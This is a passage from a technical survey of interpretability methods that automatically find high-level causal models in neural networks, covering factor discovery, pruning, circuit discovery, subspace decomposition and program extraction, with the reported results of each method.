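For a test on trained networks, Saulus and colleagues chose a task with an obvious algorithm: deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. A number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3, which can be checked from its last digit and the sum of its digits, respectively. They trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, on whole numbers below one million, and all five became almost perfectly accurate.

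UCAD then received the activations of the 96 hidden neurons on 200,000 ordinary runs, plus 500 runs for each neuron in which that neuron's activation was replaced with its value from another input. The researchers tried two and three factors and reported results for three. Afterwards, they compared the learned factors with four concepts from the expected algorithm, and with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. Each row of the table shows the best match among the factors, averaged over the five networks.

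| Concept | Correlation | Nonlinear match |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The paper's headline comparison is an average nonlinear match of 0.72 for the expected concepts against 0.07 for the controls. The individual scores look weaker, since even the three best concepts average only 0.58. The sum of the digits, which is central to the expected algorithm, scored only slightly higher than divisibility by 5.

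The evidence for divisibility by 2 is good, but the match with evenness also accounts for part of the other scores. Every number divisible by 6 is even, so the two properties have a correlation of 0.45. A factor that tracked only evenness, with a correlation of 0.80, would therefore correlate with divisibility by 6 at about 0.36, close to the 0.37 in the table. A factor that tracked only the final answer, with a nonlinear match of 0.55, would score about 0.35 for divisibility by 3. The observed 0.32 is therefore weak evidence for a separate divisibility-by-3 variable.

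The networks may have no such variable. Saulus and colleagues suggest that they may use a different strategy, perhaps a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. A network could also add up the digits' remainders after division by 3. It would then treat 2, 5 and 8 as the same digit and never compute the ordinary sum. The variable may also exist where UCAD can't find it. Every factor must drive neurons in a later layer, and the 96 neurons don't include the output, so a quantity that first appears in the last hidden layer can't become a factor.

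An interchange intervention could test whether the network uses the supposed evenness factor to judge divisibility by 6. The number 9 is divisible by 3 but odd, and 4 is even. If a researcher ran the network on 9 and replaced the factor's value with its value from a run on 4, the network should answer that the number is divisible by 6. The paper reports no such test. Saulus and colleagues name steering experiments as a next step. Until someone runs them, the factors are only candidates that correlate with some of the expected concepts.

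### Why the theorems say little about a dense network

In these networks, every neuron in one hidden layer connects to every neuron in the next. The exact graph over the 96 neurons therefore needs only two factors, one for the first layer as a whole and one for the second. Both factors have anchors, so the uniqueness theorem applies, but it identifies a trivial high-level model in which the first layer affects the second and the second affects the third. Each of these factors might also have to hold as many as 32 numbers, whereas a UCAD factor holds one.

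UCAD has to ignore weak connections to find anything more informative. The exact factor graph has 128 arrows between neurons and factors, but the sparsity limit allows only about 57 when there are three factors. The learned model therefore only approximates the network, and the theorem doesn't show that there is only one good approximation. Success on the artificial systems doesn't show this either, because their exact graphs were sparse.

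The theory also assumes that the researcher knows the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens if that number is wrong. Computing the Boolean rank is NP-complete even when the exact graph is known, and for a dense network the rank wouldn't be the right number of factors.

Anchors may also be scarce. Saulus and colleagues consider them fairly plausible in large systems, where some neurons may contribute to a single concept even if most contribute to many. Assuming that anchors exist is weaker than assuming constructive abstraction, which requires every neuron to belong to at most one variable. But whether they exist still depends on the choice of axes. In the two-neuron "and" network, neither hidden neuron is an out-anchor until the rotation is undone, so the graph over neurons merges the two inputs into one factor. Researchers might therefore do better to run UCAD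 on directions from a sparse autoencoder than on single neurons, though they would then rely on the autoencoder's assumptions too.

Deterministic activations also violate faithfulness. This may matter less for UCAD than for the PC algorithm, because UCAD predicts activations instead of testing for independence, and noise made no consistent difference in the artificial systems.

### Linear abstractions that keep the most variation

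Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, also look for a high-level model without any information about its variables. They point out that there are usually many consistent abstractions. In the addition network, for example, one consistent model computes S1 = x + y and then adds z, and another adds all three inputs in a single step.

Zhu and colleagues choose among them by minimizing two losses. The first measures how far the high-level model's responses to interventions are from the correct ones. The second favors abstractions that capture as much of the variation in the low-level variables as possible, which rules out trivial solutions. This second loss resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

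The method assumes that both models and the maps between them are linear, and that each low-level variable belongs to only one high-level variable. This is stricter than the anchor assumption. Preferring variables that vary more is also a questionable way to find a network's algorithm, because a variable that records a rare trigger barely varies in ordinary data.

### Starting from a chosen outcome

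The search becomes easier if the researcher knows which outcome to explain. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, developed a method for complicated scientific simulations in which the researcher chooses a target Y, such as the final position of an object. The high-level model contains only Y and a few independent causes:

Y = α₁Z₁ + … + αₙZₙ + β + noise

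The method learns which combination of low-level variables makes up each cause. It uses shift interventions, which add some amount to a variable's usual value and leave the variable connected to its own causes. Researchers can therefore shift many variables at once, whereas hard interventions would hide one another's effects. Training minimizes the average difference between the two routes in the definition of causal abstraction:

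loss = average over interventions i of KL( τ(low-level model under i) ‖ high-level model under ω(i) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose the method is applied to a chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, where each variable equals the previous one plus noise and the target is X4. The learned cause is Z = X3, because all the influence on the target passes through X3. But the intervention map gives equal weight to shifts of X1, X2 and X3, because shifting any of them changes the target by the same amount. A researcher can therefore read Z from X3 alone, but can change it by shifting any of the three.

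In one experiment, Kekić and colleagues simulated four objects connected by springs and gave each object random pushes. The target was the speed of the center of mass along a diagonal. With two causes, the method found the horizontal and vertical speeds of the center of mass, and weighted the pushes on each object in proportion to its mass. This agrees with Newtonian mechanics, which nobody had built into the high-level model.

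In another experiment, a ball rolled between two valleys and came to rest in one of them. The learned cause depended mainly on the ball's position and velocity just before it reached the hill between them. The ball's position near the end would have predicted the outcome better, but by then a push could no longer change it. Finding causes that can still change the outcome would also be useful in a network, where later activations often predict the answer because the network has already computed it.

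The single-cause solution is unique up to scale if the low-level model is linear, every variable has its own Gaussian noise, the target doesn't influence its possible causes, and the researcher shifts all of those causes. There must be as many independent shifts as variables. Researchers can feasibly shift thousands of activations, but a neural network is nonlinear and its activations have no noise of their own.

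In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Kekić, Schneider and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear causes. They add a small random shift to every action of a trained agent, take the total reward as the target, and learn which features of the agent's states and actions raise or lower it. They prove that a nonlinear cause that fits the effects of all shifts exactly is unique up to scaling and adding a constant, provided the noise is additive and meets a mild condition. They report that the method revealed biases and failure modes in agents that control a pendulum or play robot table tennis.

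These explanations concern the agent's behavior in its environment, because the low-level variables are states, actions and rewards. Researchers could apply the same approach to activations, for instance with the probability that a language model refuses a request as the target. They could then search for internal causes of refusal without first proposing an algorithm, but they would still have to choose refusal as the outcome to explain.

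### Using data from both levels

Other methods learn abstractions when researchers can measure some high-level variables directly. Abs-LiNGAM, by Massidda and colleagues, takes a large set of low-level measurements and a small set that also includes the high-level variables. It uses the small set to learn a linear map from low-level to high-level variables, then applies this map to the large set. Causal discovery on the mapped data gives the high-level graph. This graph rules out many paths between low-level variables, which speeds up the search for the low-level graph.

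This solves almost the opposite problem from the one in interpretability, where the low-level model is known but the high-level measurements are missing. For a network that adds numbers, a researcher could produce those measurements by calculating x + y for each input, but choosing x + y is the guess that automation is supposed to replace.

Two related methods relax other requirements. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2024) learns the map from a mixture of observational and interventional data. *New Preprint On Causal Abstraction Learning* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require interventions or matching each low-level sample to a high-level one, though it still needs samples from the high level.

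*Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* gives an algorithm that needs no high-level data if the researcher can define some of the high-level variables and knows the low-level graph. Suppose X1 influences X2 and X3, both of these influence X4 and X5, and the researcher has defined only two high-level variables, one for X4 and one for X5. These two variables have hidden common causes. The algorithm can fix this by adding one new variable made from X2 and X3, or by adding X1, X2 and X3 as three separate variables. In either extension, leaving out any new variable would bring back a hidden common cause. The paper proves that at most one such extension meets a further condition on the strengths of the high-level arrows, and that the algorithm finds it if its regressions are exact. This could help an investigator who knows an input property and an output of interest and wants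 to find what influences both. But the algorithm adds only the variables needed to account for common causes, so it can leave out steps between input and output.

The table compares what each method needs and returns.

| Method | Inputs | Main assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAD (Saulus and colleagues) | Activations, optional interventions, number of factors | Sparse factor graph, anchors, faithfulness, no hidden common causes | Variables, their neurons, arrows and mechanisms |
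| Unsupervised linear abstraction (Zhu and colleagues) | Low-level data under shift interventions, form of the high-level graph | Linear models and maps, no shared low-level variables | The consistent abstraction that keeps the most variation |
| Targeted reduction (Kekić and colleagues, 2023) | A target, data under shift interventions | Linear model with Gaussian noise, no feedback from the target | Independent causes of the target |
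| Nonlinear targeted reduction (Kekić and colleagues, 2025) | A target, data under shift interventions | Additive noise, an exact solution exists | One nonlinear cause of the target |
| Abs-LiNGAM (Massidda and colleagues) | Low-level data, a small sample from both levels | Linear models, non-Gaussian noise, faithfulness, no hidden common causes | The map and both causal models |
| Optimal transport (Felekis and colleagues) | Observational and interventional data from both levels | Known high-level graph | The map |
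| Sufficient extensions (*Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions*) | Low-level graph and data, some high-level variables | Linear models with noise on every variable, no canceling paths | The missing common causes and their map |

### When a summary loses too much

A method that reduces many activations to a few numbers also risks merging states that the network treats differently. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with cholesterol. One type, LDL, raises the risk of heart disease, and another, HDL, lowers it, so the effect of increasing total cholesterol is undefined unless the type is specified. An ordinary causal abstraction may merge two low-level values only if they have the same downstream effects.

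Xia and Bareinboim propose a weaker kind of abstraction for when this condition fails. An intervention on the high-level variable represents a probability distribution over the low-level states that share its value. For example, setting total cholesterol to a given level would mean drawing a combination of LDL and HDL that adds up to it. The prediction is then well defined, but only as an average over those combinations. In a network, a factor that merged a common harmless state with a rare harmful one could predict the average effect correctly without revealing the harmful case.

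## Searching the network for a simpler causal model

The methods in the previous section learn a high-level model from recorded activations. Researchers can also start from the network's own exact causal graph and simplify it until a small model remains. Software can delete units, cut connections and group directions while keeping the network's behavior nearly the same. In most cases, a person still has to work out what the remaining parts compute.

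### Pruning as a search over abstractions

Engineers prune trained networks to make them smaller and faster. Asiaee (2026), in *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification*, treats pruning as a search for high-level models, and a revised version of the paper has the title *Causal Mechanism Reduction*. A pruned network is a causal model with fewer variables, so interchange interventions can test whether it is an abstraction of the original. The search uses two moves:

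- Replace a unit by a constant. A unit fixed at the value c adds the same amount to everything it feeds, so the program can move that amount into the next layer's biases: b′ = b + c·W_j, where W_j holds the unit's outgoing weights.
- Fold a unit into its neighbors. Suppose the third unit in a layer is roughly twice the first plus 0.5, and the next layer reads it with a weight of 4. The program can then delete the third unit, add 8 to the weight on the first and add 2 to the bias.

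To decide which units to remove, Asiaee defines the interventional risk, which is how much the network's average loss rises when a unit is fixed at c. Measuring this exactly would take a new run over the data for every unit and every constant. A second-order Taylor expansion gives a cheaper estimate:

ΔL(c) ≈ (1/n) Σ_s [ g_s·(c − a_s) + ½·h_s·(c − a_s)² ]

Here a_s is the unit's activation on example s, g_s is the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and h_s is the curvature. The constant with the lowest estimated risk is

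c* = (Σ h_s·a_s − Σ g_s) / Σ h_s

A unit's best constant is an average that gives more weight to examples where the loss is sensitive to the unit, with a correction for the slope of the loss. The program removes the units with the lowest risk when each is set to its best constant.

If every slope is zero and the curvature is the same for all examples and units, the best constant for a unit is its mean, and the risk is proportional to the unit's variance. Choosing units by the score is then equivalent to variance-based pruning, an existing method that removes the units that vary least.

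Variance is a poor guide when curvature differs between units. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the unit's variance rises 100-fold. Its curvature falls 100-fold, so curvature cannot be uniform across units in both versions. A second score, Var(a_j)·‖W_j‖², is the same in both versions because the squared norm of the outgoing weights, ‖W_j‖², also falls 100-fold. This score measures how much the network's output scores change when the unit's mean replaces its activation, and it is exact if the unit feeds the output linearly.

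Asiaee tested both scores on the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, which has 256 units. Asiaee rescaled each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, then compared which half of the units each score kept before and after the rescaling. The overlap was 1.00 for the second score and 0.35 for the variance, which is about the overlap expected between two random halves.

The next test compared the original classifier, without rescaling, with its pruned versions on 2,000 interchange interventions. The table shows how often each pruned version predicted the same class as the original.

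| Units kept | Second score | Variance | Random choice | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.388 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.538 | 0.282 |
| 25% | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.378 | 0.217 |

The second score is only slightly better than the variance here, and the differences in the first two rows are within the noise. Folding did worse than choosing units at random, possibly because it overfits the examples used to fit the replacements. Asiaee also found strong interactions between units, which the scores don't capture because they are computed for each unit separately.

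A theorem gives a lower bound on the IIA in terms of the output distortion D, which is the average squared change in the output scores. If the original network's top class leads by at least γ after every swap, then IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ². For example, if γ is 2 and D is 0.05, the IIA is at least 95%. The bound is not useful if any swap leaves the top two classes nearly tied.

These pruned networks are still far from a model with a few variables. In a test with a known answer, Asiaee trained a network to compute "exactly one of (x1 and x2) and (x3 or x4)", which needs two intermediate variables. Keeping 32 of the 64 units in the last hidden layer gave an IIA of 0.93, and keeping 16 gave 0.81. Asiaee concludes that the method recovers the formula's structure, but the published scores show only that the pruned network behaves similarly, not which units compute "and" or "or".

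The program selects the units and their replacements automatically, but a person chooses the layer, the number of units to keep and the data. The data matters because the risk is averaged over it, so a unit that responds only to a rare trigger will be among the first removed.

### Cutting edges one at a time

Automated circuit discovery removes connections instead of units. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. The researchers first chose a behavior, prompts that elicit it, and a way to measure it. Next, they decided what counted as a node, such as an attention head or a single neuron. Then they repeatedly overwrote activations to find out which connections the behavior depended on. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates only this last step.

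One of their examples is GPT-2 Small's ability to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC also needs corrupted prompts that don't call for this behavior. Here, these are sentences whose starting year ends in 01, so that almost any ending is possible. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores the activations.
2. It starts at the output and tests each incoming edge by sending the corrupted value through it.
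3. It measures how far the circuit's predictions are from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence. If cutting the edge raises this by less than a threshold τ, it deletes the edge permanently.
4. It moves back to earlier nodes and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It also found all five component types in the known circuit.

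ACDC's result depends on the threshold and the corrupted prompts. In two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC performed poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros. In one experiment, the order in which it tested the edges also changed the result. This can happen when two edges carry the same information and either one is enough, because ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

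### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

ACDC tests each edge only once, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to get such guarantees. One of their queries is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that by itself produces the network's output on a given input. A network with 100 neurons has 17 trillion possible circuits of 10 neurons, so checking them all is impractical.

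Many versions of this query are NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer them in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Some other circuit queries are harder still, and even a fast solver for NP problems would probably not make them tractable. Making the network shallow doesn't generally remove the difficulty. In many cases, the problem also stays hard if the circuit may exceed the minimum size by a fixed number of neurons or a fixed factor, or if the algorithm may sometimes fail.

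Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest query, and it is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the behavior and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break the behavior, but it may be much larger than necessary. These circuits are easier to find because deleting a network's neurons one by one always yields one. The full network shows the behavior and the empty one doesn't, so some deletion must break it. The neurons present just before that deletion form a quasi-minimal circuit, and the neuron deleted next is one the circuit needs.

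The hardness results concern the worst case among all multi-layer perceptrons. Training may produce networks that are easier to search, so a heuristic such as ACDC can work well on a particular network without working on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some of the hard queries can be translated into standard problems with well-understood solvers. But they suspect that the worst case is relevant in practice, because existing heuristics often disagree with one another and return unfaithful circuits.

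### Circuits over features

The nodes of a circuit can also be SAE features, which are often easier to interpret than attention heads. An attribution graph connects features in successive layers with weights

W_ji = e_j · J · d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i in the earlier layer, J contains the derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's, and e_j is the encoder direction of feature j. The weight estimates how much feature j's score changes when feature i changes slightly. Researchers can use the same weights to predict the effects of many interventions without running the model again for each one.

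*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that these predictions often fail for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The third feature is inactive, so its value is zero. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature becomes active with a value of 2.9, and the second drops to zero. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second feature falls to 2.8 and the third stays at zero.

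Li tested five pairs of public SAEs on Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and the features that became active or inactive made up most of the total change. On one pair, the median error of the standard graph was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The margin graph, a version that selects the top k features again after adding the predicted changes, reduced the error to 0.121.

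However, the margin graph was worse at predicting the language model's output in a test of subject-verb agreement. When Li converted the predicted features back into activations, the sudden jumps produced a larger change than occurred in the model itself. Part of the sensitivity therefore seems to come from the SAE's cutoff rather than the network's computation. The cutoff also makes graphs harder to reproduce. When Li transferred a graph between SAEs trained with different random seeds, much of it disappeared because the corresponding features fell just below the cutoff in the other SAE.

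Once a researcher has trained the SAEs and chosen a prompt, software can build the graph automatically. The researcher then has to interpret the features. Different features are active on different inputs, so the graph for one prompt may not apply to another.

### Circuits over neurons

Researchers turned to SAE features partly because they believed that circuits of individual neurons would be too large to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neuron circuits can be just as small as SAE circuits. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and scored each circuit on the two tests from the first section. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when the researchers fix every node outside the circuit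 at its average value, so a perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness is the share that remains when they fix the nodes inside the circuit instead, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. They also closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using a better method for estimating each neuron's effect on the output. Working with neurons removes the need to train SAEs and avoids their reconstruction errors.

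A circuit of two hundred neurons is still not a high-level model. A person would probably describe this task with one variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, and one rule for choosing the verb, but the circuit doesn't identify either. In the addition network, a circuit might show that L3 receives input from x and y and affects the output, but L3 could store their sum or the two numbers separately. Someone has to propose what L3 stores and test the proposal by intervention.

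Arora and colleagues did this for a two-step task, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for specific steps, such as finding the state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. This is closer to a causal model with a variable for the state. However, they were repeating an earlier case study, so they knew which steps to look for.

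### Dividing activations into subspaces

A high-level variable can take many values, but an SAE feature or a neuron often responds to just one or a few of them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) therefore looks for subspaces that could each hold a whole variable. A variable can have only one value at a time, so if the previous word is "the", it can't also be "under". The method assumes that a network stores the values of one variable in the same subspace and different variables in different subspaces.

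Suppose one variable has three values, stored along three directions in a horizontal plane, and another has two values, stored along the vertical axis. Only one value of each variable is active at a time, though its strength can vary. If we look only at the horizontal plane, the activations lie on three lines, so each one has close neighbors. If we look at a vertical plane, which mixes the two variables, the activations spread out and their neighbors are farther away.

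The method learns a rotation R that makes the neighbors as close as possible:

minimize (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist( ĥ_n^(s), nearest neighbor of ĥ_n^(s) ), with ĥ_n = R·h_n

Here ĥ_n^(s) is the part of the nth rotated activation that lies in subspace s. Training starts with many small subspaces of equal size, and the program merges any two that share too much information. This produces subspaces that are as independent as possible. The method resembles ICA, except that each component can have many dimensions. It also has a similar weakness. If one layer stores both x and x + y, the program may merge them because they are dependent.

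Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information that known circuits pass along, such as the previous word or the position of a repeated name. For each piece, they swapped one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it.

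| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two versions) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The averages include versions of the score that adjust for each subspace's size or variance. Without these adjustments, clusters of SAE features did better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also report results for the settings that scored best on these same tests, so the average is probably somewhat optimistic.

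They then applied the method to larger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they used prompts whose text contradicts what the model learned in training, for example by claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model used its stored knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one affected whether it copied from the text. Each had little effect on the other mechanism. This is good evidence that the method can separate two mechanisms without being given a proposed algorithm, although the full circuits in this model are unknown.

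The method divides the activation space into subspaces automatically, once a person has chosen settings such as the threshold for merging. A person then names each subspace by reading inputs that produce similar activations in it. In one layer of GPT-2, different subspaces encoded the current word, the previous word, the position and the topic, but some small subspaces had no clear interpretation. The method also doesn't find the arrows between subspaces. Huang and Hahn suggest using the weights to work out which subspaces each attention head reads from and writes to. The resulting circuit would apply to every input, unlike one made of SAE features.

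### Combining several hand-written models

A single high-level model may be right for only some inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to test a different candidate model for each possible stage of the calculation. Some candidates store one input, others store the sum of two, and the last stores only the complete sum. In the first four layers, the network stored the three numbers separately, and by the last layer it stored only their total. In the layers between, the candidates that store the sum of two numbers were only partly accurate, although x + y was more accurate than the other pairs.

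To describe these middle layers, Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different candidates:

1. For every candidate and every pair of inputs, the program records whether the interchange interventions in both directions succeed.
2. It gives each candidate as many inputs as possible while keeping the IIA within that group above a chosen level.
3. It keeps the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats the process with the rest.
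4. Any remaining inputs go to a trivial model that stores only the final answer. This model always fits, but it says nothing about how the network reached that answer.

Requiring a higher IIA leaves more inputs with the trivial model. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single candidate explained more than half of the inputs when the required IIA was 100%, but one combination explained 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, each candidate explained all the inputs on its own, so combining them made no difference.

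A person writes all the candidates, and the program only assigns inputs to them. The assignment is a list of inputs, so it doesn't explain why the network would treat them differently. It also comes from the same interventions that determine the score, and it ignores swaps between inputs in different groups. The method is therefore more useful for showing where a hand-written model fails than for finding a new one.

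### Declaring the answers instead of an algorithm

DAS requires a complete algorithm, but its training uses only the algorithm's answers after each swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, therefore ask the researcher only for a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. They call the list and rule together a "semantic program" and the learned subspace a "carrier".

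Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. One question asks what color coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A. These labels, in order, are the list of possible answers. After a swap, the model should choose the position it chose in the source question. If it chose the fourth option there, it should now answer "A" to the coconut question. The training target is the model's own probability for each position in the source question, so nobody has to provide the correct answers or explain how the model finds them.

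On a public benchmark with three language models, the method matched or beat DAS in 10 of 12 comparisons at each method's best layer, and trailed by about one percentage point in the other two. Much of its advantage came from more data and longer training, and the two methods performed about equally when given the same amount of both. The method did worse than DAS on another task, which involves facts about entities, because the model spread its probability over many answers.

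Training a carrier on the model's own answers instead of the correct ones helps when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained carriers on science questions, about 80% of which Gemma 2 2B answered correctly, and then tested swaps from questions it had answered incorrectly. The carrier trained on the model's own probabilities transferred the wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for one trained on the correct answers. This is an advantage for interpretability because a high-level model should describe what the network does, including its mistakes.

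The method still needs a person to choose the variable and list its possible values. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but for the carry in addition, the researcher must calculate the sum with and without the carry. On that task, the carrier in Llama 3.1 8B reached an IIA of only 64% at its best layer, about the same as DAS. As with DAS, the learned subspace may not be unique and may work through a dormant pathway.

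Finding a carrier also doesn't show how the network computes the variable or whether other variables matter. Muratore and Mathis trained carriers for the option's position on letter-labeled questions, then tested them on digit-labeled ones. Swaps from digit-labeled questions into letter-labeled ones succeeded more than 92% of the time, but swaps in the other direction succeeded less than half the time. The model therefore seems to use something besides the carrier to answer digit-labeled questions, and the semantic program has no variable for it.

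## Extracting programs and using language-model agents to propose hypotheses

Program extraction and language-model agents both produce candidate high-level models that people can read directly, unlike pruning and circuit discovery. Program extraction turns a trained network into an automaton or a few lines of code. Language-model agents write a hypothesis in plain words and can run experiments to test it. So far, extraction has worked mainly on small networks trained for a single task. Agents can also study large language models, but they often test their hypotheses badly or not at all.

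### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of activations, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton works similarly, but it has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted automata from networks that accept or reject sequences. They used Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton from two kinds of queries. A membership query returns the right answer for one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is right on every sequence and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

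Suppose a network accepts a sequence of a's and b's if the number of a's is a multiple of 3. L* could learn this as follows:

1. The program runs the network on short sequences. The network accepts the empty sequence and "b", and rejects "a", "aa" and "ab".
2. Two states are enough to explain these answers. The proposed automaton accepts until the first a and rejects from then on.
3. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the network accepts.
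4. The sequences "a" and "aa" must therefore lead to different states, because adding another a gives a rejection in one case and an acceptance in the other. The program splits the rejecting state in two, and the automaton is now correct.

Running the network answers membership queries, but it can't answer equivalence queries because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore divide the space of activations into finitely many regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a rough copy of the network. If this copy and the proposed automaton classify a sequence differently, the program runs the network on that sequence. Either the automaton was wrong and the sequence is a counterexample, or the regions were too coarse and the program divides them further.

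For any behavior that a finite automaton can describe, the smallest such automaton is unique apart from the names of its states. Extraction is therefore guaranteed to identify that automaton if the equivalence queries get correct answers. But the automaton shows only what the network has to remember between symbols, here the number of a's modulo 3. A network that internally counted modulo 6 would yield the same automaton, which wouldn't show how either network computes its next state.

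### Turning a recurrent network into code

MIPS, a method that Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Opening the AI black box*, also looks for the formula behind each update. It works in four steps:

1. It trains recurrent networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest one it finds that makes no errors.
2. It simplifies the weights. Rotating or stretching the state doesn't affect the output if the surrounding weights undo the change, so a trained network's weights usually look random. MIPS looks for coordinates in which many weights are zero or whole numbers.
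3. It looks for discrete values in the state. If a state variable takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values are then 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5.
4. It makes a table of how these integers or bits change at each step, then searches for a simple formula that fits the table.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. If p and q are the two digits in the current column, the extracted program computes

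output = carry XOR p XOR q

new carry = 1 if carry + p + q > 1, otherwise 0

This is ordinary written addition, and MIPS found the carry without being given it as a hypothesis. The searches described earlier started with the carry and looked for where a language model represents it.

The simplification step makes the extracted program much easier to read. For a network that sums the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step started five variables at values such as 198 and −11 and mixed the variables together at every step. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. A change of coordinates turns one version into the other, so we can't tell from the network's behavior which is right. MIPS chooses the simpler one by convention.

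MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, each with a Python program that made no errors. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write the programs from examples, solved 30, but failed on 13 of those that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn, so the 30 tasks MIPS didn't solve are failures of extraction. The researchers identify two main causes. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers in the table, so no simple formula fit. Other networks stored continuous quantities and had no discrete states to find, for example when the task was to report the most frequent number so far.

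### Decompiling transformers

Transformers process many positions of a text in parallel, so MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues built for recurrent networks, doesn't apply to them directly. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate them into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One operation, "select", scores how relevant each position is to the current one. Another, "aggregate", uses these scores to compute a weighted average:

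v(i) = Σ_(j≤i) a_ij · w(j)

Here w(j) is a variable's value at position j, and the weights a_ij come from the scores and add up to 1. A third operation applies a function at each position separately.

The initial translation is exact if a linear function can replace layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations. But every path through the network becomes a separate variable, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string gave a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes operations that barely affect the predictions and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with named operations such as "same token". This left only three lines, which average the characters into a histogram and output the character with the largest share. For "abaca", the shares are 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for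 b and c.

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and checked whether they still worked on inputs of up to 150. They counted decompilation as successful if the program gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Network works on longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
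| Algorithms | No | 3 | 0 |
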